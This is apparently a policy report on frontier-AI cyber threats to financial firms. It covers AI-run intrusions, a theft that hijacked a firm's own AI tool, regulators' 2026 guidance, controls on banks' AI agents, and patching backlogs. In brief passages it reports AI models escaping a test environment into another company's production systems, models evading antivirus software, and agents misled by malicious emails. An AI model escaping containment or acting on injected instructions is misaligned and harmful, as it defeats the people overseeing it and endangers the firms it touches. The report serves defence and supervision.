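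The break-ins required no new techniques. The attackers mostly used simple, openly available tools, and only a small number of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-assisted campaigns up to that point had exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy weakens this conclusion, at least for an unmonitored network.

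Anthropic could detect this campaign because the attackers used its service. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer can see what it is doing. Public cases may therefore underrepresent such attacks, so the number of public cases is a poor measure of how common AI-run attacks have become.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported on in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews. The attackers also hijacked an AI tool.

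The AI tool belonged to Binance, not the attacker. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI speeds up an outsider's attack, because fake interviews are an old way to deceive people and the preparation took months. It is much better evidence of the threat from an attacker hijacking a firm's own AI tool. Tighter limits on the tool's permissions might have helped.

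Banks should be careful about generalizing from the size of the loss. Lambert notes that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks, which makes it a poor indicator of whether newly found flaws are causing new harm.

Neither case includes a before-and-after measurement of speed. The cloud breach that Sygnia documented comes closer, but the estimate of time saved depends on a judgement about how long the same intruder would have taken without AI.

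### Can models outperform skilled attackers?

British authorities appear to have given different answers within eight weeks. In a joint statement in May, the FCA and its partners said frontier models were more capable than skilled practitioners. On 9 July, Bailey wrote that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world.

The two positions are compatible if the first is about individual tasks and the second about whole operations. The joint statement gives no test results, but AISI's findings support it for many separate skills. AISI's expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and Mythos Preview solved most of them. Someone attacking a bank also has to stay hidden for days and cope with changing systems while defenders try to shut them out.

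Bailey listed several limits at the time. The most advanced models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. They could be too expensive for poorly resourced attackers to use at scale, and developers restricted the most powerful versions to trusted partners. He warned that further progress could quickly ease some of these limits, and by December it had done so.

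**Restricted access** has weakened the most. Bailey expected similar abilities to spread through open-weight models, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. It refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to get around any safeguards.

Moonshot had tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about hacking from the training data while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But it still outperformed its predecessor. The filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability but didn't prevent it, probably because coding skill carries over to attacks.

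Banks get some warning because open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The December result is within that range. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. AISI's December tests didn't cover exploit development, Kimi K3's weakest area, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up there.

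Cost is now a minor obstacle to the kind of attack AISI simulates. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost around $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success when 3 in 10 attempts succeed, and about $420 when 1 in 10 does. In July AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate for Mythos Preview was far higher, at thousands of dollars per attempt. A campaign against a large bank could last much longer than a test run and cost correspondingly more, but that would hardly deter a group that hopes to steal millions.

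**Reliability** has improved unevenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro still failed in most of its attempts on the new ranges. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the earlier Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed approaches, but had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges. GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy is far better. Models have also reached real systems unintentionally. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 several OpenAI models left a test environment and got into another company's production systems. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the most capable models are unreliable, though how consistently they would succeed against an active security team remains untested.

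**Stealth** is the limit with the least evidence either way. In March 2026 the NCSC described attacks by the models of that time as noisy and fairly easy to detect. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 have worked around antivirus software on Doing Life, so they can avoid at least one automated defence. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but the December ranges had neither. Until researchers run such tests, a bank cannot know how much warning it would have of an AI-run intrusion.

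## What do financial regulators ask of firms, and how binding is it?

Between April and August 2026, financial regulators in Canada, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union told firms to prepare for faster attacks, without waiting for tests against defended networks. Their requests largely overlap. They ask firms to install patches faster, expose fewer systems to the internet, check on suppliers, and practise recovering from an attack.

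The regulators' 2026 documents created very little new law. Firms' legal duties come mainly from older rules on technology risk and operational resilience, and regulators used the new documents to explain how they want firms to meet those rules as attacks speed up. A bank may not break a rule just by ignoring one of these documents, but it could still breach the older rule behind it.

### The older rules that carry the obligation

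In the EU, the main rule is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a December 2022 regulation that applies directly as law. It requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, test their systems, handle and recover from incidents, and control risks from technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Their joint statement of 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), calls the EU framework technology-neutral. A bank's duties are therefore the same whether a person or an AI model attacks it.

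The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, sets binding standards for operational risk (CPS 230) and information security (CPS 234). Under CPS 234, a firm must keep its security in proportion to the threats it faces. The law firm Corrs calls this "a threshold that moves as the threat environment does" in *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. Security that met the standard in 2025 could fall short in 2026 even if neither the firm nor the wording of the standard had changed. The "severe but plausible" test in the British resilience rules has a similar effect.

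Canada relies on guidelines from its banking supervisor, OSFI. B-13, from July 2022, covers technology and cyber risk, E-21 covers operational resilience, and B-10 covers suppliers. These guidelines are formally less binding than an EU regulation or an Australian standard. They contain principles that OSFI expects institutions to follow, and its supervisors judge institutions against them.

Suppose a bank takes 60 days to patch a website, and criminals break in through a flaw that the patch would have fixed. Even without the 2026 documents, the European Central Bank could object under DORA, APRA under CPS 234 and OSFI under B-13. But the newer documents would make the delay harder to defend, because the bank's supervisor had already warned that patching needed to speed up.

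### Requests with a deadline or a threat of enforcement

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, which it calls significant institutions. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and timelines. Each bank's ECB supervisory team then discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. By 7 December the ECB was reviewing the plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

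The plan has to cover areas such as patching, monitoring, suppliers and recovery, but banks have more freedom over the specific actions in each area, which Buch offers only "for consideration". She is stricter about open findings on technology and security from earlier inspections and from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which banks must address without delay. Each finding concerns a known weakness at a particular bank, so that bank would find it hard to argue that the request doesn't apply to it.

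The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. The delay frees up time at banks, where the people who answer the questionnaire may also be the ones who need to speed up patching.

The Australian regulator APRA (2026) made the most explicit threats. It examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI, then wrote to all the firms it supervises on 30 April. It listed what it expects "at a minimum" and said it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

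The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and licenses financial services firms, followed on 8 May. In an open letter, it called cyber resilience "a core licensing obligation", as Corrs reports. ASIC directed firms to table the letter at their board and risk committees, according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*. Tabling the letter is a small administrative step, but it leaves a record, so directors of a firm that is later attacked cannot easily claim that nobody told them about the risk.

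ASIC has already used existing law in this area. It cites a court outcome against FIIG Securities, an investment firm, to support the view that firms must be able to show that their cyber controls work and are proportionate to the business. Corrs says directors' general duty of care includes overseeing technology risk, citing a 2026 Federal Court decision, *ASIC v Bekier*. An Australian director could therefore be personally liable without any new rule on AI.

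The two Australian regulators then held nine roundtables with more than 380 firms and other organisations, and published the results on 27 August as *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (APRA and ASIC, 2026). The paper is less binding than its tone suggests. One of its firmest statements is that a firm that would debate key decisions for the first time during an incident should treat this as "a priority gap". Corrs presents this as a message from the regulators, but it comes from an appendix of example questions that roundtable participants thought boards should ask themselves. A firm would be unwise to ignore it, since both regulators chose to publish it, but the obligation to plan for incidents comes from the older standards.

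### Advice that leaves the choice to firms

In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury used strong language in their joint statement of 15 May, judging that firms "should be taking active steps". They said boards should understand frontier AI well enough to set direction, and investment plans should take account of old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to fix more flaws, faster and more often, including flaws in open-source software. They should also consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

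None of this adds to firms' duties, which are still set by the existing operational resilience rules. The authorities say in a footnote that they are not setting new expectations. For examples of good practice, the statement refers firms to a document on cyber resilience that the regulators published in October 2025.

OSFI's April bulletin is more tentative. It expects institutions to ensure that their governance covers emerging threats, and ties this to principles in B-13 and E-21. It then gives detailed measures that institutions "can consider", including testing and installing suppliers' patches faster and adding restrictions to protect systems that a bank cannot patch immediately. OSFI also suggests cryptographic checks on internal messages, so that employees can tell genuine instructions from AI-written imitations.

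The ESAs' statement goes into more technical detail than the British one, but the three authorities say its annex creates no additional requirements and isn't a comprehensive checklist. According to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*, the statement was their first to suggest measures specifically for frontier AI. They propose, for example, that firms extend automated patching to backup and disaster-recovery systems, which a bank might otherwise leave until last. If the main system and its backup share an unpatched flaw, an attacker who can exploit it can disable both.

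Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued an advisory on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), by the consultancy Waystone, lists six groups of measures. Most are familiar security practices, such as stronger logins for powerful accounts, timely patching and backups that nobody can alter. MAS also asks firms to consider whether their security teams could cope with many more attacks. Firms can easily overlook this, because a bank can have sound procedures but too few people to carry them out during several incidents at once.

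### Papers that place no duty on firms

The Financial Stability Board published 12 sound practices for consultation on 10 June and took comments until 22 July. The first four concern governance, the next six concern the stages of developing and using an AI system, and the last two concern cyber risk and suppliers. The Board calls them a "menu" and doesn't intend them as an international standard. Its decisions are not binding, and a firm that adopts every practice must still comply with local law.

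Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and heads the Bank of England, gave a more urgent warning in August. He wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies, that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" facing the financial system, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. He asked firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. The letter has political weight but is not binding.

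The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted its warning under EU law and published it in the Official Journal, but its requests are mainly for public authorities, so the warning is less binding on banks than its legal form suggests. The ESRB wants supervisors to give cyber risk appropriate priority and to make sure that boards are committed, plans are ready and money is available. Any effect on a bank would come through its own supervisor. The ESRB had already raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

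The discussion paper from Dubai's regulator, the DFSA, is the least binding, because firms there cannot treat it as a statement of what the regulator requires.

Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that American regulators had set no formal expectations on frontier AI by 29 May. American banks still had to follow existing cybersecurity rules. But an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders gave smaller banks, which did not attend, less guidance than a published letter would have.

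| Authority | Date in 2026 | Main requests | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI | April | Faster patching, limits on AI autonomy, tested recovery | Measures to consider; B-13, E-21 and B-10 contain the expectations |
| MAS, as summarised by Waystone | 17 April | Basic security, patching, protected backups, AI for defence | Advisory |
| APRA | 30 April | Informed boards, an inventory of AI uses, controls on agents | Expectations alongside binding standards; APRA threatens enforcement |
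| ASIC, as summarised by Mallesons | 8 May | Reassess cyber plans, protect critical systems, table the letter at board level | Open letter; existing licence obligations bind |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | 15 May | Faster repair, supplier checks, quick recovery | No new expectations; existing resilience rules bind |
| Financial Stability Board | 10 June | 12 sound practices for firms' own use of AI | Consultation on a non-binding menu |
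| ESRB | 25 June | Supervisors to prioritise cyber risk and coordinate | General warning, mainly to authorities |
| ECB, in the letter from Buch | 7 July | Action plan by 31 October, repair of known weaknesses | Supervisory request that relies on DORA |
| ESAs | 31 July | Prevention, detection and resilience testing | Examples only; DORA binds |
| APRA and ASIC | 27 August | Decisions made in advance, tested recovery | Report of industry discussions; CPS 230 and CPS 234 bind firms that APRA supervises |

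### Which documents cover a firm's own agents?

Most of these authorities had outside attackers in mind. Their advice would help a bank resist a criminal group that attacks with AI, but much of it offers little help with an AI agent that the bank runs itself. The difference is easy to miss because the controls for both threats have similar names.

The ESAs recommend monitoring behaviour for anomalies to catch intruders who have got past the outer defences and are moving between systems. A bank could follow that advice fully and still not notice that its own invoice agent has started paying a new supplier every few minutes, because the agent isn't an intruder and its login is valid. To catch this, the bank would need to know what the agent normally does and compare each tool call with that pattern.

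Access control has the same problem to a lesser degree. The ECB and the ESAs recommend least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. The ESAs also mention just-in-time access, where an account has powerful rights only while a task lasts. A bank can apply both principles to an agent's account as well as an employee's. But least privilege doesn't determine how much access an agent needs, particularly when the agent chooses its own steps.

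APRA deals with agents most directly. It found that firms' systems for managing identities and access had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It also found that many firms relied on written policies or checks after the event to control how staff used AI tools, and lacked enforceable technical restrictions. This second finding concerns employees' use of AI, but the weakness would be more serious with an agent, which might act against its instructions after reading a malicious email.

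Based on these findings, APRA expects strong management of privileged access, controls over agentic and autonomous workflows, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Where AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible way to continue the operation without the AI. APRA also expects continuous monitoring, because many firms tested their AI systems only at particular moments and might miss a control that later stopped working.

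OSFI makes similar suggestions more briefly. It suggests limits on autonomous actions and appropriate human oversight for high-impact decisions. It doesn't define a high-impact decision, so each bank has to work out whether, for example, a £40 refund counts and whether ten thousand such refunds do.

| Authority | Limits on the firm's AI | Human approval or oversight | Detection of unusual behaviour | Tests |
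|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA and partners | General access management | None named | General detection | Containment capability, but no test named |
| MAS, as summarised by Waystone | None named | None named | Continuous monitoring for attacks | Recovery procedures |
| OSFI | Limits on autonomous actions | High-impact decisions | Behaviour-based detection of threats | Simulated AI attacks and realistic recovery tests |
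| APRA | Controls over agents and their access | High-risk decisions | Continuous monitoring of AI systems | Security tests before and during use |
| APRA and ASIC | General identity controls | AI security tools | General monitoring | Shutdown decisions, backup and recovery |
| ECB, in the letter from Buch | General least privilege | AI security tools | Signs of intrusion | Exercises with fast, large-scale attacks |
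| ESAs | General least privilege and just-in-time access | None named | Behaviour of intruders | Resilience tests with AI-assisted attacks |
| Financial Stability Board | Example of an agent barred from transactions | Oversight matched to risk and autonomy | Ongoing performance monitoring | AI scenarios in cyber exercises |

What regulators ask of firms differs most between outside attacks and firms' own AI agents when it comes to testing. Several authorities want firms to rehearse an attack from outside. Buch suggests exercises in which attackers use previously unknown flaws to break into many systems, destroy data or disable a cloud service. A bank that runs such an exercise will learn how long it takes to restore payments, but not necessarily whether it can stop its own agent mid-task, cancel the agent's credentials and identify every payment the agent made.

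The Australian regulators APRA and ASIC, in their joint paper, come closest to asking firms to test whether they can stop an AI agent. They ask whether firms have made decisions on escalation, shutdown and recovery before an incident and tested those decisions under pressure. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn about unintended actions by increasingly autonomous agents. However, they don't specify what a firm should be able to shut down or how quickly. A bank could therefore answer the question by rehearsing the closure of its website, without ever trying to stop an agent.

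Some guidance is written specifically for agents, including the six cyber agencies' advice to use them only for low-risk tasks. APRA and ASIC list that document among the resources firms "may consider". The most detailed advice on agents is therefore in the documents with the least legal force.

This imbalance may become harder to justify as banks use more agents. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, said that most current uses involve limited autonomy but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion. To limit an agent's permissions, a bank must first know that it has the agent. The ESRB points out that it is difficult to understand where a firm has deployed AI, because it can be part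 of customer services, internal processes and suppliers' products.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, says in FSI Paper 28 that existing frameworks need faster execution and no new regime is needed. Most of the authorities above agree. Buch wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. The ESAs (2026) called DORA and the EU's AI Act "a solid foundation" when they backed the ESRB's warning, but worried that the speed and scale of attacks could undermine firms' resilience.

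*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. If most banks fall short of the rules they already have, adding more could take staff away from fixing existing problems. The low scores are more worrying than the 92% figure, which doesn't show on its own how exposed the banks are because some of the deficiencies may be minor.

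New legislation would also be slow. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for makers of software and hardware, in October 2024, but it will not fully apply until December 2027. Open-weight models have been catching up with the most advanced closed models within months. Detailed rules for today's models would probably take effect after those models were obsolete.

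But the same review can support the opposite conclusion. Many weaknesses remained even though DORA was already law and the ECB had inspected banks and run a stress test in 2024. Asking banks to do the same things faster might not work if they had not done them at the normal speed. This is an argument for firmer enforcement more than for new rules. The ECB's deadline and its follow-up with each bank are a step toward firmer enforcement, but their value depends on what the ECB does about a bank with a poor plan.

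In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported that by December some people wanted authorities to go further, with "quick and dirty" answers and action on poor patching by large technology companies. The ESRB had warned in June that there was no fully effective way to deal with attacks that hit many institutions at once, and that firms could not solve the problem by defending themselves separately.

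Even the ESRB doesn't propose replacing DORA, which it calls a comprehensive framework. It wants authorities to use their existing powers with more urgency, cooperate, and consider updating their tests and expectations. Few of these authorities dispute that the older rules cover AI-assisted attacks on a bank, but they disagree on whether those rules are specific enough and whether they apply to everyone whose actions matter.

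A weakness of the 2026 documents from the British authorities, OSFI, APRA, the ECB and the ESAs is that none sets a maximum time for installing a critical patch. Buch asks each bank to review its own limits, including those that relate to patching more often. If one bank cuts its target from 60 days to 30 and another cuts it from 10 days to 2, both have sped up, but only the second is likely to be ready for an exploit that arrives within a week.

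A fixed deadline would cause problems too. Firms test patches because a faulty one can stop a payment system. The ESRB warns that if too many critical patches arrive together, institutions may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less. If a bank had to install every patch within 48 hours, it could cause the kind of outage that testing is meant to prevent. Regulators could avoid this by varying the deadline by system, with a shorter one for a public website than for a core ledger, or by requiring extra protection whenever a bank misses the deadline.

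The gap is clearer for software makers. A bank cannot install a patch that its supplier hasn't produced, yet Buch reminds banks that they remain fully accountable for the risks of outsourced technology. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but until December 2027 banks will have duties under DORA that their suppliers don't fully share. DORA also lets the ESAs directly oversee a group of critical technology providers. The ESAs have asked those providers how they are handling the new risks and expect to reflect them in examinations during 2027. That should help with the largest suppliers, but not with the small open-source projects that many banks also depend on.

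The case for more specific rules is also stronger for agents than for outside attacks. Existing rules require banks to control access and manage operational risk for agents, as for any other technology. But the authorities don't agree on even the basic controls. APRA expects human involvement in high-risk decisions, OSFI suggests it for high-impact ones, and the British joint statement doesn't mention it. An international bank using the same payment agent in all three countries could therefore face three different standards for when a person must approve a transfer.

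Regulators may have good reasons to wait. They have seen few public incidents involving agents at banks, and a detailed rule could lock in a poor design. APRA will consider whether it needs to take further policy action. Until regulators are more specific, each bank has to decide what its agents may do alone and be ready to defend that decision to a supervisor under rules written mainly with people and ordinary software in mind.

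## Can firms fix vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them?

Financial firms that use frontier AI to look for flaws are struggling to keep up with the results. The first theme of the FCA's review of their experience, published on 2 September 2026, was that discovery is accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. An AI model can report many suspected flaws, but a bank still has to check each one, decide how urgent it is and repair it without breaking the service that depends on it.

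### From a finding to a confirmed fix

Suppose a bank's mortgage website uses an open-source component to read the documents that applicants upload. An AI model examines the code and reports that a specially made file could let an attacker run commands on the web server.

A specialist first has to validate this finding by reproducing the problem on a copy of the system and checking that an outsider could reach the faulty code. If the website rejects that type of file before the component opens it, the flaw may be harmless there. If the flaw is genuine, the bank ranks it against the others awaiting repair.

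The bank then needs a patch. Its developers can write one for the bank's own code, but for an outside component they usually wait for the maintainers. Before installing the patch, the bank tests whether it closes the flaw and whether the website still works. Open Security Architecture's *SI-02 Flaw Remediation*, which restates an American security control, calls for both tests. It also treats the repair as an emergency change, so the patch doesn't have to wait for the routine schedule. The bank might install the patch on one server at night, watch for problems, and then update the rest.

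Finally, the bank confirms that the attack no longer works and that it has updated every copy of the component, including those on backup servers. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, and in certain cases the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) also requires federal agencies to check whether one got in before they installed the patch.

AI speeds up the early steps most, including validation, where a model can build a working exploit to prove a flaw is real. But a bank that receives more findings still has the same test systems, the same few developers who understand a 20-year-old ledger, and the same hours in which it can take payments offline. The FCA says work may pile up at several points, including validation, engineering staff, patch testing, emergency change controls and evidence that flaws have been fixed.

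### What firms told the FCA

The FCA talked to firms about how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier AI. Its review summarises what they reported, without giving the number of firms or measuring how long they took to fix vulnerabilities. The review is therefore better evidence of where firms have trouble than of how far behind they are. It introduces no new rules, but the law firm Linklaters thinks it previews the questions supervisors are likely to ask.

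The review's other four themes help explain why repair lags. Firms described frontier AI as a test of the organisation because it reveals whether anyone is responsible for a risk and whether there are enough engineers to deal with it. They said a model's value depended less on which model they used than on its harness, and firms told the Bank of England the same. Without information about the firm's systems, a model can produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to validate or act on.

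Basic security practices also mattered more, because a firm that doesn't know where it uses a component cannot know what to patch. Firms still relied on human specialists to validate findings and set priorities. Some firms have started with a few targeted uses of AI to learn where validation stalls and whether their change processes can handle more findings.

Figures from outside the review support the same conclusion. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. The mean gap between public disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack is under a day. Neither figure is specific to banks, and the second covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so it doesn't show that they will use every new flaw within a day. But 43 days is far too long to leave the flaws they do use unresolved.

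Software makers are also issuing more fixes. UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, notes that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and 75 security issues in its May update, when its monthly total is usually below five. Many more may follow, since Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found.

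### How a backlog grows

In a hypothetical bank, AI tools produce 1,000 findings a month, of which 300 are genuine flaws. The bank can fix 180 a month, so its backlog grows by 120 a month and reaches 1,440 after a year. If the bank repaired flaws in order of arrival, one confirmed at that point would wait eight months.

Specialists also have to dismiss the 700 false findings. If each takes two hours, that is 1,400 hours a month, or the work of about nine full-time employees. A better harness could filter out most of the false findings, but the backlog would still grow by 120 unless those employees could move to repairs, and someone who is good at judging exploits may not be able to change a payment system's code.

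Buying another AI scanner could make a bank's backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities grow faster. The scanner would help only if it found some vulnerabilities that were more urgent than those the bank was already going to fix.

The flaws in the growing backlog were there before anyone found them, so the backlog doesn't show that the bank is becoming less secure. However, an attacker with a similar model may be able to find them too. A long queue is acceptable if the bank repairs the dangerous flaws first. If 30 of the 300 genuine flaws each month could lead to serious harm, a capacity of 180 repairs is more than enough, provided the bank can tell which 30 they are.

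### Why severity scores are a poor guide

Many organisations rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The basic score assesses each flaw on its own, according to how an attacker would reach it, what access they would need beforehand and how much damage could follow. Vulnerability chaining undermines this method because one flaw can provide the access that another requires.

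Suppose a bank has four flaws:

| Flaw | Score | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote takeover of an isolated test server | 9.8 | None, because the server connects to nothing of value |
| Unlimited password guesses on the staff login page | 6.5 | Can provide an employee's account |
| Ordinary users can become administrators on the payment server | 7.0 | Gives control of payments, but requires an account |
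| Public website reveals staff usernames | 5.3 | Provides names to try on the login page |

A bank that fixes the highest-scoring vulnerabilities first will start with the test server. An attacker would ignore that server, collect usernames from the website, guess a password and take over the payment server.

Looking at the whole path also gives the bank more choice about what to repair. Limiting password guesses might take an hour, while the patch for the payment server might need two weeks of testing. The bank can block this route today by limiting the guesses, but it still has to patch the server because an attacker could get an employee's account another way, such as by phishing.

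Several firms told the FCA that they increasingly rank flaws by how much disruption an attack using them would cause. They consider how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, what the attacker would need first, and which business service would suffer. They also consider existing controls and what else depends on the vulnerable system. This method requires an accurate map of the firm's systems and their connections, which is one reason the FCA emphasises the basics so heavily.

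Other bodies have also moved away from relying on severity alone, but they disagree about what should replace it. FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share threat information, drew on the experience of members with access to frontier models for its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory*. The advisory recommends giving more weight to any flaw that outsiders can reach, even if nobody has exploited it.

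CISA ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Past exploitation is strong evidence of danger, but it becomes known only after someone has been attacked. FS-ISAC's approach protects firms earlier but produces a longer list of urgent repairs. CISA keeps its list shorter by letting agencies defer lower-risk flaws. None of its four criteria covers combinations of flaws, so an agency could defer a minor flaw that completes an attack path.

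Firms may also have to rank more vulnerabilities themselves. Cimpanu (2026), in *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*, reports that new entries have overwhelmed the US government's vulnerability database after a lapse in funding. Its staff now add details only for certain classes of flaw, such as those that attackers are already using and those in software on US government networks. A bank with specialised financial software may find little help there.

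### Days or hours instead of weeks

In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together British financial firms and authorities, published guidance on frontier AI. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), CMORG indicated that firms may have to make repairs in days, and in some cases hours, instead of weeks. FS-ISAC advises firms to assume that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities or soon will, and to set repair deadlines of hours or days, depending on exposure and risk.

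CISA has set fixed deadlines for repairs, which the main financial regulators have avoided. Federal civilian agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within three days (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). These flaws are on exposed systems, and attackers have already exploited them, can exploit them automatically and can use them to take full control. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. Banks don't have to follow the directive, but CISA "strongly encourages" others to adopt similar practices, according to Inside Privacy.

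Even three days can be too long to patch a flaw. On the Tuesday of the week CISA issued its directive, Ivanti patched a flaw in Sentry, a product that controls how mobile devices reach a company's systems. Cimpanu reports that attacks began on Thursday, hours after researchers published a detailed description of the flaw. An organisation that took the full three days to install the patch would have been exposed when the attacks started. Cimpanu doesn't say whether the attackers used AI.

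Firms can spend much of the time between a patch's release and its installation waiting. CMORG advises firms to agree emergency routes for repairs in advance, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*. A bank could decide beforehand who may approve an urgent patch at a weekend and which tests the patch must still pass. When a firm formally states which risks it will accept, CMORG also wants it to cover the trade-off between repairing quickly and keeping services available.

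That trade-off exists because every change to a working system can break it. Suppose that 1% of the hypothetical bank's repairs cause an outage. At 180 repairs a month, the bank can expect 1.8 outages. If it raises its pace to 300 to stop the backlog from growing, it can expect 3. The outcome depends heavily on what happens to testing:

| Repairs per month | Share causing an outage | Monthly change in backlog | Expected outages per month |
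|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1% | +120 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 1% | 0 | 3 |
| 300, with rushed testing | 2% | 0 | 6 |
| 300, with better testing | 0.6% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 420 | 1% | −120 | 4.2 |

The 1% rate is illustrative, and the real rate would vary by system. A ten-minute failure of the staff directory matters much less than a halt to payments. But the calculation shows why a bank cannot ignore the outages that faster patching may cause, since these also count against its impact tolerances. UK Finance warns that faster patching could cause outages, limit testing and create "change fatigue" among the staff who do the work.

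In May, the FCA and its partners asked firms to fix vulnerabilities faster while limiting the operational risks of doing so. Automated testing is the most direct way to do both. FS-ISAC recommends automatically testing every code change across all applications, which could let a bank finish in an hour checks that used to take employees days. This works less well for old systems that lack reliable automated tests, which are often the systems a bank is most afraid to change.

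FS-ISAC also recommends putting repairs ahead of non-critical updates and product launches. If the bank postponed 120 other changes a month that carried the same 1% risk, it could make the extra 120 repairs without raising the expected number of outages, but some products would be delayed.

### When a patch cannot come in time

Sometimes there is no patch to install, because the supplier has not written one yet or no longer supports the product. In other cases a patch exists but fails the bank's tests.

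A bank can then make the flaw harder to reach. Segmentation divides a network so that computers in one part cannot freely connect to those in another. If 400 office computers can connect to a vulnerable ledger server but only three need to, the bank can block the other 397. An intruder in the office network would then have to get into one of the three before reaching the server. The bank can also limit who may log in to the server, or place a filter in front of a website to block requests that look like the known attack.

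None of these measures repairs the flaw. A filter may miss a new version of the attack, and an AI model can quickly produce many versions. Removing the system from the network is safer, and CISA lets agencies that do this extend a patching deadline. A bank could disconnect an old document archive for a week, but it could hardly do the same with its payment system.

CMORG accepts substitute protections where a firm cannot patch immediately. FS-ISAC is more sceptical. It tells firms to end long-standing exceptions wherever a patch exists and not to assume that other controls are enough. A bank can follow both if it treats segmentation as a temporary measure until it can patch and gives every exception an end date. Otherwise, it may keep relying on segmentation and never install the patch.

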